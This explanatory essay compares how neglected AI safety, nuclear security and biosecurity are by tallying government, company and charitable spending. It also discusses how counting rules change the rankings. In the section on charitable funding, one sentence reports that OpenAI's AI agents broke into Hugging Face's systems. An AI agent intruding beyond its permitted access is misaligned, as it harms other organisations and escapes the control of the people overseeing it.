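# Is AI safety still more neglected than nuclear and biological risk once government and company spending is counted?

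## What neglectedness measures and what could count towards it

AI safety, nuclear security and biosecurity are fields of research, policy and practical work to prevent global catastrophes. AI safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as systems that escape human control or help someone build a weapon. (Many people use the phrase more broadly, to include problems such as biased hiring software and rude chatbots.) Charitable funders, AI companies and governments all pay for it. *A genealogy of AI safety* traces the history of about 115 organisations in the field, including funders, policy institutes, companies and government bodies. Nuclear security, in the broad sense common among donors, is work to prevent nuclear war, keep weapons and bomb material away from terrorists and stop more states from acquiring them. Governments pay for nearly all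 of it. Biosecurity is work to prevent natural, accidental or deliberate disease outbreaks from becoming catastrophes. Gregory Lewis, who studied such risks at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, guessed that an outbreak begins to threaten civilisation when it kills roughly a tenth of humanity. Governments also provide most of the money for biosecurity, and philanthropy provides about 1%, according to a rough estimate in *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*.

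Neglectedness means how few resources already go to a problem. Donors and researchers use it to help judge how much good an extra dollar or worker would do. They have long called AI safety more neglected than nuclear or biological risk, usually based on spending estimates. These estimates depend heavily on what they include. For biosecurity alone, they range from about $1 billion to about $130 billion a year.

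### The three-factor formula

Holden Karnofsky devised the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the grantmaking project that grew into Open Philanthropy and now bears the name Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote a quantitative version in late 2014, according to *ITN framework*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then published it. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, tractability is the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve, and neglectedness is the amount of resources already at work. Written as ratios, the three multiply to the quantity a donor wants to know:

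$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}}}_{\text{importance}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% increase in resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\text{\% increase in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

"% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar.

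If a field already has *R* dollars, one more dollar increases its resources by the fraction 1/*R*. Neglectedness is therefore the reciprocal of the field's total, so an estimator who misses nine-tenths of the money will make the field look ten times as neglected as it is. 80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Its staff treat a lead of four points, a hundredfold difference, as reasonably reliable, and consider a lead of three or less a close call. A change in counting rules that multiplies the leading field's total by ten would lower its score by two points, which is half of a four-point lead.

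Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, separates three meanings of the word: that extra resources would pay for more promising work, that you care about the cause more than society does, and that few people or dollars go to it now. Only the first matters in itself. The other two are easier to measure, and Oesterheld regards them as proxies for it. Past spending can indicate the value of the next dollar because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so a crowded field has fewer good ones left and returns diminish. For example, mass immunisation of children is an excellent way to improve health, but governments and large foundations already pursue it hard, so a new donor will struggle to find an unvaccinated child they could reach cheaply.

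Neglectedness is weaker evidence of marginal impact when other funders are well informed. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes the extreme case, in which all donors share the same values and know the same facts. They would move money between causes until the last dollar did equal good in each, and a cause would go unfunded only if it deserved no money. Real funders fall well short of that, but governments don't spend at random either. A small budget is good evidence of opportunity when it is small for reasons unrelated to impact, such as voters and politicians giving little weight to future generations.

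### Logarithmic returns

The marginal value implied by a spending gap depends on how returns change as spending grows. The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Cotton-Barratt derives this in *Areas of endeavour* for fields that consist of many separate problems. The derivation assumes that the problems range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with about as many at each level, and that hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones. For example, if the first batch of problems costs $1 million to solve, the next batch brings about the same benefit but costs $10 million, and the one after that costs $100 million. Benefit then grows as *k* ln *R*, where *R* is the resources spent and *k* is a constant for the field, so the value of one more dollar is *k*/*R*.

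Take two fields of equal importance in which a doubling of resources would solve 10% of the problem. A donor adds $1 million to a field of $10 million. That is a 10% increase, or 0.14 of a doubling, and it solves about 1.4% of the problem. The same $1 million in a field of $1 billion is a 0.1% increase and solves about 0.014%. The dollar goes about 95 times as far in the small field. (The ratio falls a little short of 100 because $1 million is large enough, in a field of $10 million, to use up some of the best opportunities itself.)

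Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds support for logarithmic returns in drug approvals, industrial experience curves and the history of research. The rule is an approximation, and he expects it to fail most often near the beginning and end of a field. In one of his spreadsheet models, 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, receive equal effort in parallel. Doubling the total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, while the logarithmic rule predicts a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor is 1.9.

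Knowledge of a particular problem should also override the rule. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls logarithmic returns an "ignorance prior" and offers the COVID-19 vaccine as a counterexample. The commenter argues that going from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, since neither sum could pay for delivery to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. The assumption of logarithmic returns is least secure for AI safety because it is the youngest of the three fields.

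### Choices behind every total

A counting rule is a stated decision about which spending to include, and the biggest choice is whether the spender's motive matters. The purpose test counts money spent in order to reduce catastrophic risk. The effect test counts money in proportion to how much it reduces that risk, whatever the motive. Suppose a city spends $50 million on hospital ventilation to cut staff sick days, and the ventilation would slow a lethal pandemic about as well as $5 million of dedicated work. The city's biosecurity spending is then zero under the purpose test and $5 million under the effect test. The researcher Carl Shulman leaned towards the purpose test in a June 2023 comment under *What would it look like for AIS to no longer be neglected?*, when he said the thing to watch was whether media attention would lead more than a few hundred people to work on the problem "as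 such".

80,000 Hours usually counts only what it calls direct effort, which amounts to a purpose test, because indirect effort is hard to measure. It concedes that indirect effort can be the larger part, as with ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. It argues that the tractability estimate offsets this omission. Suppose a field has $10 million of direct spending and indirect effort worth another $90 million. The total is $100 million under the effect test but $10 million under the purpose test, which makes the field look ten times as neglected. However, each 1% added to direct spending raises the effective total by only 0.1%, so tractability falls to a tenth and the product of the two factors stays the same. Rankings based on spending alone omit tractability, so they lack this correction.

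Money meant to reduce a risk can also go to work that barely affects it. Suppose a government sets up a $200 million programme against biological catastrophe and spends $180 million of it on detecting anthrax in the post. Anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person, so it is unlikely to cause a global pandemic. Raw spending is $200 million, but quality-adjusted spending, which counts money only to the extent that it bears on the risk in question, might be $20 million or slightly more. Applying the same discount to all spending, whatever its purpose, gives the effect test. Lewis adjusted biosecurity spending in this way, from billions of dollars a year down to about $1 billion, and called the adjustment a guesstimate.

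The discount is hard to set even for a single kind of project. According to *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a wastewater programme has far better prospects if it looks for a stealthy engineered virus in a country with good sewage treatment than if it looks for deadly animal-borne diseases in a country with little treatment. A budget would list both as wastewater surveillance.

Most estimates measure the resources a field receives each year, but the argument for logarithmic returns concerns everything ever invested, since a problem solved in 1970 is no longer available as an easy win. If two fields each receive $100 million a year, one for the past fifty years and the other for only the past year, the first has received fifty times as much in total. *ITN 201* (Lizka, 2025), an essay on how these estimates go wrong, lists forgotten past investment as a common reason why a problem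 looks more neglected than it is. However, some of what past investment produced is later lost, as when vaccines expire or a treaty lapses, so adding up decades of investment overstates what an old field still has.

Some spending would happen whatever a donor did. Suppose a new law will require a laboratory to buy a $1 million air filter next year, and a donor buys it now. Total spending rises by $1 million this year but is unchanged over the two years, so the donor has bought one year of earlier protection. 80,000 Hours therefore suggests asking how likely someone else is to step in. The answer affects the value of a new dollar, but it is a poor reason to exclude existing work from the count, because a filter already in place leaves one fewer good opportunity no matter who would have paid for it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's safety work should not be excluded just because it results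 from commercial pressure.

Current spending can also overstate neglectedness when more money is expected. Suppose a field receives $50 million this year, and parliament has already approved $500 million a year from next January. The current figure makes a project that can wait look more neglected than it is, because the new budget will probably cover it. It is still the right figure for a project that must finish by December. Lizka advises particular care with global problems that are gaining attention, where future investment is likely to be large, but warns that some opportunities close before the money arrives.

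### Equal rules and unequal fields

A comparison between fields must count the same kinds of spending in each. If the total for AI safety includes the safety teams inside AI companies, the nuclear and biological totals must include what reactor operators spend on safety and what drug companies spend on pandemic preparation. The same rule applies to exclusions, so a comparison that leaves out a missile-warning radar because a defence ministry built it to fight wars must also leave out the chatbot training that an AI company does to please its customers.

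The boundaries must also match within each field. If the biosecurity total includes spending on ordinary flu preparation, the estimate of biosecurity's importance must include the harm from ordinary flu. Lizka calls the usual mistake "mismatched boundaries", where importance is judged by a broad mission but spending is counted for only a narrow list of projects. The fields being compared should also be similarly broad. 80,000 Hours notes that narrow, well-chosen problems such as malaria tend to score better than broad ones such as global health. Comparing technical AI research with the whole of biosecurity is therefore biased towards AI.

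Symmetry has a serious weakness. The three fields are structured so differently that the same rule can catch most of one and almost none of another. Suppose two fields each receive $1 billion, with charities giving 40% of the money in one and 1% in the other, and governments giving the rest. Counting only charitable money gives $400 million and $10 million, so the second field looks forty times as neglected although the totals are equal. Counting only government money gives $600 million and $990 million, which reverses the ranking. Lizka describes this as comparing unrepresentative slices, and considers the danger greatest when the problems differ in structure. Counting more sources of money does not fully solve this, because nuclear programmes often have their own budget lines, whereas much biosecurity happens inside hospitals and general epidemiology, and much AI safety inside ordinary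 engineering. A purpose test finds work that people have labelled but can miss the rest. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* calls the attempt to draw a boundary around biosecurity "a doomed project", though it still makes an estimate.

Separate rules for each field would be worse, because readers could not tell whether a difference came from the fields or the rules, and an advocate could pick whichever rule suited the cause. It is better to apply the same rules to all three fields, state the boundaries, count more kinds of spending until each total is reasonably complete, and check whether the ranking changes. This method is reliable only when the gaps are large. The biosecurity estimate comes with about 70% confidence that it is right to within a factor of two or three under its own definition, and to within a factor of about five once the definition itself is in doubt. If the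 totals for two fields were each wrong by a factor of five, in opposite directions, the ratio between them would change by a factor of 25. An error that large could erase a tenfold lead in neglectedness or reduce a hundredfold lead to fourfold.

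## Published estimates for the three fields and how they changed

Estimates for AI safety usually add up the budgets of a list of organisations, so they miss any work that whoever compiled the list has not heard of. Estimates for nuclear and biological risk usually start from government budgets and then discount them, so their accuracy depends on the size of the discount, which is nearly always a guess.

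### AI safety budgets from 2014 to 2017

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) added up the budgets of organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The total was $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with $10.5 million forecast for 2017. In 2014 almost all the work took place at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but by 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

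The Centre counted spending by its purpose, and applied that test quite strictly. It left out mainstream computer science on verifying and controlling software, even where it might prove useful, and policy work on near-term AI. For organisations that worked only partly on AI safety, it estimated the relevant share from their lists of projects. Some inclusions were generous, though. The breakdown of the 2017 forecast includes about $1 million, nearly a tenth of the total, for the Center for Applied Rationality, which trains people in reasoning.

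The count included company researchers from the start. The Centre asked some of them, and some people outside the companies, how much time they spent on safety, and assumed a cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. At the end of 2016, Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them recent arrivals.

The definition stayed the same, so the near-quadrupling of spending between 2014 and 2016 was mostly new money, but it probably overstates the growth in work. Several key researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Centre estimated that such a move could raise a researcher's cost roughly tenfold without adding anyone to the field.

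Some sources instead give a figure of $9 million for 2017, sometimes crediting it to the Centre. It may come from 80,000 Hours, whose AI profile once put spending at $9 million, according to Sadoff's *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*. The difference between $9 million and $10.5 million is much smaller than the differences discussed below.

### Grant databases and company payrolls

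By the end of the decade the estimates had reached tens of millions of dollars. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) put spending on AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million a year. 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement alone spent about $40 million in 2019. Its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, gave an estimate of around $50 million for 2020.

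Large funders publish their grants, so their spending can be tallied more carefully. In 2022 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave about $73 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in small grants to individuals, gave about $5 million. The FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million between February and August, but its parent company, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November and some recipients had to return the money. These total about $117 million. The equivalent tally for 2023, which also includes the US National Science Foundation and some smaller donors, is $79.8 million, with most of the fall due to the loss of FTX.

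That tally excludes company spending. One way to estimate it is to work out what the companies' safety teams would have cost as independent non-profits. In 2023 the four relevant companies were DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a small London start-up. Their teams had perhaps 5 to 40 people each, with median salaries of $150,000 to $360,000. Doubling the salary bill to cover taxes, benefits, offices and computing gives a total of about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

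The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two tax returns. Total expenses were 1.6 times wages at MIRI and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Using 1.6 instead of 2 would lower the $32 million estimate to about $26 million, while using 3.3 would raise it to about $53 million. Even the higher figure may be too low, because a company with its own data centres can give a safety researcher far more computing power than a charity can afford.

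Counting company spending and about $2 million from individual donors along with the grants raises the 2023 total by 43%, from $79.8 million to $114 million.

University research could change the total more than company spending does. Its contribution beyond the big funders' grants is about $220,000 a year if only academics with ties to effective altruism count, but could be as high as $64 million if related work by other academics is included. The estimate behind the tally is about $1 million, plus $10 million in 2023 from a National Science Foundation programme that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for. The nearly 300-fold difference between the low and high figures depends only on how closely research must relate to advanced AI to be counted.

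### The 80,000 Hours profiles

80,000 Hours has published figures for all three fields, and people often rely on them to compare the fields. It has revised its profile of each field at a different time and on a different basis.

80,000 Hours no longer gives a spending total in its AI profile. Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, explained that in 2025 a new profile replaced the 2022 article, which covered existential risks from AI in general. The replacement, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, counts people rather than dollars to argue that the problem is neglected. The organisation's career guide does include a current dollar figure. A chart in *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts annual spending on AI alignment and control, the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend and containing those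 that don't, at $1 billion.

The nuclear profile has changed in the opposite direction. Until 2024, 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* put quality-adjusted spending at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Staff at 80,000 Hours guessed that the world devoted $10 billion or more to preventing nuclear war, then lowered that figure. They reasoned that much of the money protects a single country or gives it an advantage over a rival, and that much of the nonproliferation budget has little to do with a war in which hundreds of warheads go off.

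Hilton (2024) rewrote the profile that June. The new version lists some of the budgets behind the guess:

- about $2.5 billion for nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that looks after the country's warheads
- about $1 billion for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency
- about €200 million for nuclear safety, security and verification at the International Atomic Energy Agency
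- about $125 million for the organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests
- about $8 million for the State Department's arms control bureau and $10 million for the UN's disarmament office

These add up to a little under $4 billion, but the profile estimates a total of "something like $10 billion", so more than half rests on guesses about China, Russia and other spenders whose budgets are hard to see. The profile then cuts this to $1 billion because governments concentrate on terrorism and proliferation and give little attention to large-scale nuclear war. Hilton offers no calculation for the 90% cut and describes the estimate as extremely uncertain. He notes that the result is close to 80,000 Hours' figure for pandemics, but this is weak support because that figure was also a guess.

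That guess was Lewis's $1 billion, from an earlier profile on biological risk. The current profile, 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, gives no adjusted figure in its summary. It cites an estimate that the world spends about $130 billion a year on preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks, and puts US biodefence spending at $17 billion in 2019 and $27 billion in 2026. The career guide puts spending aimed at worst-case pandemics at "probably under $10 billion" and shows it as $10 billion in its chart.

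The earlier estimates were $1 billion for pandemics (Lewis), roughly $3 billion for nuclear war (the geometric mean of the endpoints of the old profile's range) and $50 million for AI safety (the 2022 profile). By these figures, AI safety looked 20 times as neglected as pandemics and about 60 times as neglected as nuclear war. In the newest figures from the same organisation, spending on AI alignment and control equals quality-adjusted spending on nuclear risk and is a tenth of spending on worst-case pandemics.

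### New money and new definitions

| Estimate | Year of spending | Field | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2014 | AI safety | Budgets explicitly aimed at existential risk | $1.75 million |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | 2017 (forecast) | AI safety | The same, with company researchers | $10.5 million |
| *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | 2020 | AI safety | Work on the worst risks from AI | about $50 million |
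| Tally of published grants | 2023 | AI safety | Charitable funders and the National Science Foundation | $79.8 million |
| The same tally, extended | 2023 | AI safety | Adds four companies and individual donors | $114 million |
| 80,000 Hours, career guide | Current | AI safety | Alignment and control only | $1 billion |
| 80,000 Hours, old profile | About 2020 | Nuclear | All sources, quality-adjusted | $1–10 billion |
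| 80,000 Hours, 2024 profile | About 2024 | Nuclear | Governments, before adjustment | about $10 billion |
| 80,000 Hours, 2024 profile | About 2024 | Nuclear | Governments, quality-adjusted | about $1 billion |
| Lewis | About 2020 | Biological | Whole portfolio, quality-adjusted | about $1 billion |
| 80,000 Hours, pandemic profile | About 2024 | Biological | All spending on disease outbreaks | about $130 billion |
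| 80,000 Hours, pandemic profile | 2026 | Biological | US biodefence only | $27 billion |
| 80,000 Hours, career guide | Current | Biological | Worst-case pandemics | under $10 billion |

For AI safety, the rise from $10.5 million in 2017 to $114 million in 2023 was mostly real. Both totals use a purpose test and include company researchers. Their methods differ most in how they assign money to years. The Centre for Effective Altruism tried to count money in the year when the work took place, so it spread one large set of grants from the Future of Life Institute over 2016, 2017 and later years. The 2023 tally counts a grant when the funder awards it. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave $11 million to a Berkeley research centre for five years of work, and the tally counts the full amount in 2021. This method makes single-year totals uneven but barely affects an elevenfold increase over six years.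 Higher costs explain some of the growth, since the assumed cost of a company researcher rose from $300,000 to as much as $600,000.

The increase from $114 million to $1 billion is harder to break down. The career guide estimates that around 1,000 people research alignment and control, which works out at $1 million per researcher. At the 2023 rates of $300,000 to $600,000 each, they would cost $300 million to $600 million. The other $400 million to $700 million would have to come from higher pay, more computing or a broader definition of what counts. The spending per researcher also suggests that company money makes up much of the total, because few charities spend $1 million a year on each researcher.

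The nuclear figure shows no sign of new money, since 80,000 Hours put the unadjusted total at about $10 billion both before and after the 2024 revision. If we take $4 billion as the average of the old range, for reasons explained below, the adjusted estimate fell by three-quarters entirely because the discount became steeper. The only real change in funding that the profile reports is that the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest charitable funder, left the field, and charitable spending fell from about $50 million a year to about $35 million. That drop is far too small to show up in a total measured in billions.

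The gap between the $1 billion and $130 billion estimates for biosecurity comes entirely from different definitions of the field, not from growth in spending. US biodefence spending does appear to have grown, from $17 billion to $27 billion, although inflation over those seven years accounts for part of the increase.

### The claim that nuclear risk receives fifty times as much

An early 2024 comparison of the two fields used the old range for nuclear spending, $1 billion to $10 billion, and the 2023 grant tally. To get a single number for nuclear spending, it treated the ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where equal steps are equal ratios. This distribution suits quantities that could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

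The median of this distribution is the geometric midpoint of the range, √(1 × 10), or $3.16 billion. Its spread, σ, follows from the fact that the 5th and 95th percentiles of a bell curve each lie 1.645 standard deviations from the middle:

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 10}{2 \times 1.645} = 0.70, \qquad \text{mean} = 3.16 \times e^{\sigma^2/2} = \$4.04 \text{ billion}$$

The mean is higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. Dividing $4.04 billion by $79.8 million gives 50.6, so nuclear risk received about 51 times as much as AI safety. (Nuclear is the larger field here, although the ratio has also appeared online with the two fields swapped.)

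The mean is a questionable choice for judging neglectedness. Under logarithmic returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/*R*, so the relevant average is of 1/*R* rather than *R*. For this distribution, that average corresponds to a budget of $2.48 billion, which makes AI safety 31 times as neglected, using the same inputs.

Critics immediately and correctly objected that the $79.8 million estimate left out safety work inside AI companies. Adding spending by the companies and individual donors lowers the ratio to about 35.

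They also pointed out that the nuclear range has no cited source, and one called the numbers "entirely made up". The reply was that the profile describes where the money goes, and that $4.04 billion is only 4.9% of the $82.9 billion that nuclear-armed states spent on their weapons in 2022. This comparison shows that the figure is not absurd, but it is hardly evidence that the right share is 4.9% rather than 1% or 15%. The 2024 revision partly answers the criticism by listing several agencies' budgets, but it gives no calculation for the discount that lowered 80,000 Hours' estimate to the bottom of its old range.

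Critics also objected to what the range includes. It probably covers nonproliferation programmes, security for bomb material, reactor safety and perhaps some maintenance of the weapons themselves, much of which has at best a loose connection to preventing nuclear war. The critics proposed instead adding up spending on the State Department's arms control work, parts of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and a handful of similar offices, which they expected to give a much lower figure. Defenders of the comparison answered that most of these programmes do bear on the risk, because nuclear war is more likely when more states have nuclear weapons, and because faulty systems can cause accidents. They added that the range was already quality-adjusted. Both points are fair, but they don't make the number reliable. Everyone agrees that some discount is right, but they disagree about its size, which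 no one has measured.

The most damaging objection is that the nuclear total counts government work more broadly than the AI total does. It includes a share of the work of diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers. An equally broad total for AI would include officials who regulate technology and draft AI laws, and the critics thought it could also reach billions of dollars. The reply conceded the point in principle but held that such work, after adjusting for quality, added little in early 2024 and would matter a great deal within a few years or decades. To erase the gap, government work on AI would have needed to be worth about $3.9 billion a year after adjustment, which seems implausible for 2023. But a quarter of that amount would have cut the ratio from 35 to below 4.

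The original ratio of nuclear to AI spending looks unreliable when recalculated with the newest figures. It is about 9 with $1 billion for nuclear risk and $114 million for AI safety, but 1 with the career guide's $1 billion for AI alignment and control. The second comparison uses a nuclear figure discounted by 90% and an AI figure that, as far as the chart indicates, was not discounted. Before the discount, the nuclear figure is ten times the AI figure. 80,000 Hours still judges nuclear risk to be "probably less neglected than reducing risks from AI".

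Some critics rejected using a combined total. They argued that governments spend heavily on nuclear risk but charities spend almost nothing, and that the most valuable charitable projects are often ones a government can't pay for, such as challenging its own policy. They concluded that donors should look only at charitable spending. Others replied that government money still reduces the risk and so still uses up opportunities. They added that if neglectedness counts only one kind of funder, importance should count only the part of the problem that kind of funder can solve. Neither side offered evidence on how much good an extra charitable dollar does in a field where governments already spend billions.

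## Charitable funding compared on its own

Charitable money is the easiest kind to trace, because large funders publish their grants. It can also move fast. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people each have $400,000 to $500,000 from which they can approve grants between the main rounds, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors. (Manifund is itself a small grantmaker.)

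Some work also has few possible funders besides charitable donors. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, argues that governments pursue narrow national interests in nuclear policy, and that private donors check them by funding independent analysis and public campaigns. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, funds unofficial talks on nuclear stability between the US, China and Russia. In AI, researchers may instead need independence from companies. For example, The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

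A charity-only comparison leaves out government and company spending, as well as private money that isn't given as grants. Some of that private money goes into US election campaigns, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*, and some goes into investments. Coefficient Giving now invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it funds. A tally that sorts gifts by recipient could count the donated shares as malaria funding.

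### AI safety grants in 2025 and 2026

The bulletin's figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The comparable total for 2023 was $79.8 million, so charitable funding grew about sevenfold in two years and may more than triple in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Its own forecast of commitments |
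| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million | Target in old job adverts |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | $30 million | $100 million | Upper limit of its plans |
| Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund in Britain and Sweden | No figure | $100 million | Plan, with over $60 million raised by August |
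| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons, a new shared grant round | $0 | $45 million | Forecast for the first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | Estimate |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | Estimates and plans |
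| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** | |

The 2025 total is fairly solid. Coefficient Giving's share comes from its public grants database, which lists $324 million from its fund for advanced AI and $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports $351 million for technical safety research, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting new organisations). With that figure, the total for all funders is $508 million. The 2025 total could also be too low, because Astralis has no entry for that year even though it gave away more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

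The 2026 total is much less certain. Longview's $200 million is a target from hiring materials that it has since taken down. A counter on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of the year, which would be about $350 million over the full year at the same pace. The bulletin's forecast for the Tactical Opportunities Fund is $40 million, but Manifund's own grants database lists $25 million. Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is better supported, since it committed $352 million in August alone. However, a commitment can pay for several years of work. Redwood Research's latest grant, for example, is more than $70 million over two years.

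That grant is also missing from Coefficient Giving's public database, along with $160 million for an organisation called Resolution and $10 million for a new institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. The three grants come to about $240 million, three times the field's charitable total for 2023, so a tally based only on public databases would now miss a lot of charitable money.

Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training charity that now makes grants itself. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, is spending most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 grants, which Coefficient Giving's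 $1 billion might already include. Removing that $29 million, along with everything from BlueDot, Manifund, Lightcone Commons and the Long-Term Future Fund's successor, lowers the total by $97 million, or about 5%.

The plans and guesses matter more than the overlaps. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gives nothing, and every funder except Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives half of what the bulletin expects. The total for 2026 is then about $1.3 billion, still more than double the 2025 figure. (Later years depend partly on AI share prices, to which Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects the main donors are heavily exposed.)

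### Nuclear security after the MacArthur Foundation

Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020, according to Toma, who used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group. About $15 million of this came from the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave the field.

In 2015 the MacArthur Foundation set a goal of ending production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Its *Nuclear Challenges* dates its final grants to 2022, and the programme ended in 2024. The board had found significant evidence that grantees were having an impact, but decided that "there was no longer a line of sight" to the goal, as the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reported. The departure is therefore weak evidence that nuclear work in general is a poor use of charitable money. It does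 show that a field can lose funding because donors doubt its progress, which makes a small budget a less reliable sign of good opportunities. Open Nuclear Network, which works on reducing nuclear risk, expects donors to keep holding back from arms control unless something changes their priorities or their expectations of impact.

Toma predicted in 2022 that annual giving would fall only to about $42 million, because Longview planned to give around $10 million a year. Longview expected that money to come from the FTX Future Fund. After FTX collapsed, Longview had only about $500,000 for nuclear weapons policy in 2023.

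Total giving was already falling before MacArthur made its last grants. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a forecasting question, lists annual totals from the Funders Group's database. They rise from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then drop to $27.2 million in 2021, the last year listed. Late reporting may explain part of that drop. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a summary of conversations with senior people in early 2024, puts the total at perhaps $30 million.

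Since then, in April 2025, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) announced a new joint fund of up to $10.2 million with Longview, Founders Pledge and other donors. The fund was planned for an initial two years, so it adds at most about $5 million a year, and less if the donors would have spent the money on nuclear work anyway. Carnegie describes itself as the field's largest remaining philanthropic funder, with more than $160 million in grants over four decades. Coefficient Giving committed more than twice that amount to AI safety in August 2026. This evidence fits a current total of about $35 million a year for nuclear security, the figure in 80,000 Hours' 2024 profile.

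### Biosecurity grants

Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and exceeded $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. These figures are a minimum for the field because they cover only one funder. They also leave out the vaccine and disease-surveillance work that large health foundations support for other reasons. Some of that work would count under the effect test.

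Comparing the two fields within Coefficient Giving's grants avoids the problem of missing funders. It committed 5.6 times as much to AI safety as to biosecurity in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025. If biosecurity grants continue at the same pace for the rest of 2026, they will reach about $225 million, and the ratio of AI safety to biosecurity grants will be about 4.4. Both budgets have therefore grown several times over, biosecurity's slightly faster.

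### How the ranking reversed

| Year | AI safety | Nuclear security | Biosecurity (Coefficient Giving only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $10.5 million, including company researchers | $72.9 million | |
| 2019 | about $40 million | $49.8 million | |
| 2020 | about $50 million, all sources | $33.5 million | |
| 2023 | $79.8 million | about $30 million | |
| 2025 | $566 million | about $35 million | $65 million |
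| 2026 | $1.85 billion expected | about $35 million | over $150 million by September |

In 2017, nuclear security received about seven times as much charitable money as AI safety. AI safety probably overtook it around 2020, though the early AI figures are rough and come from estimates that use different definitions. By early 2024, charities were giving AI safety more than twice as much as nuclear security. The claim, debated at the time, that nuclear risk received fifty times as much money as AI safety was based entirely on government budgets.

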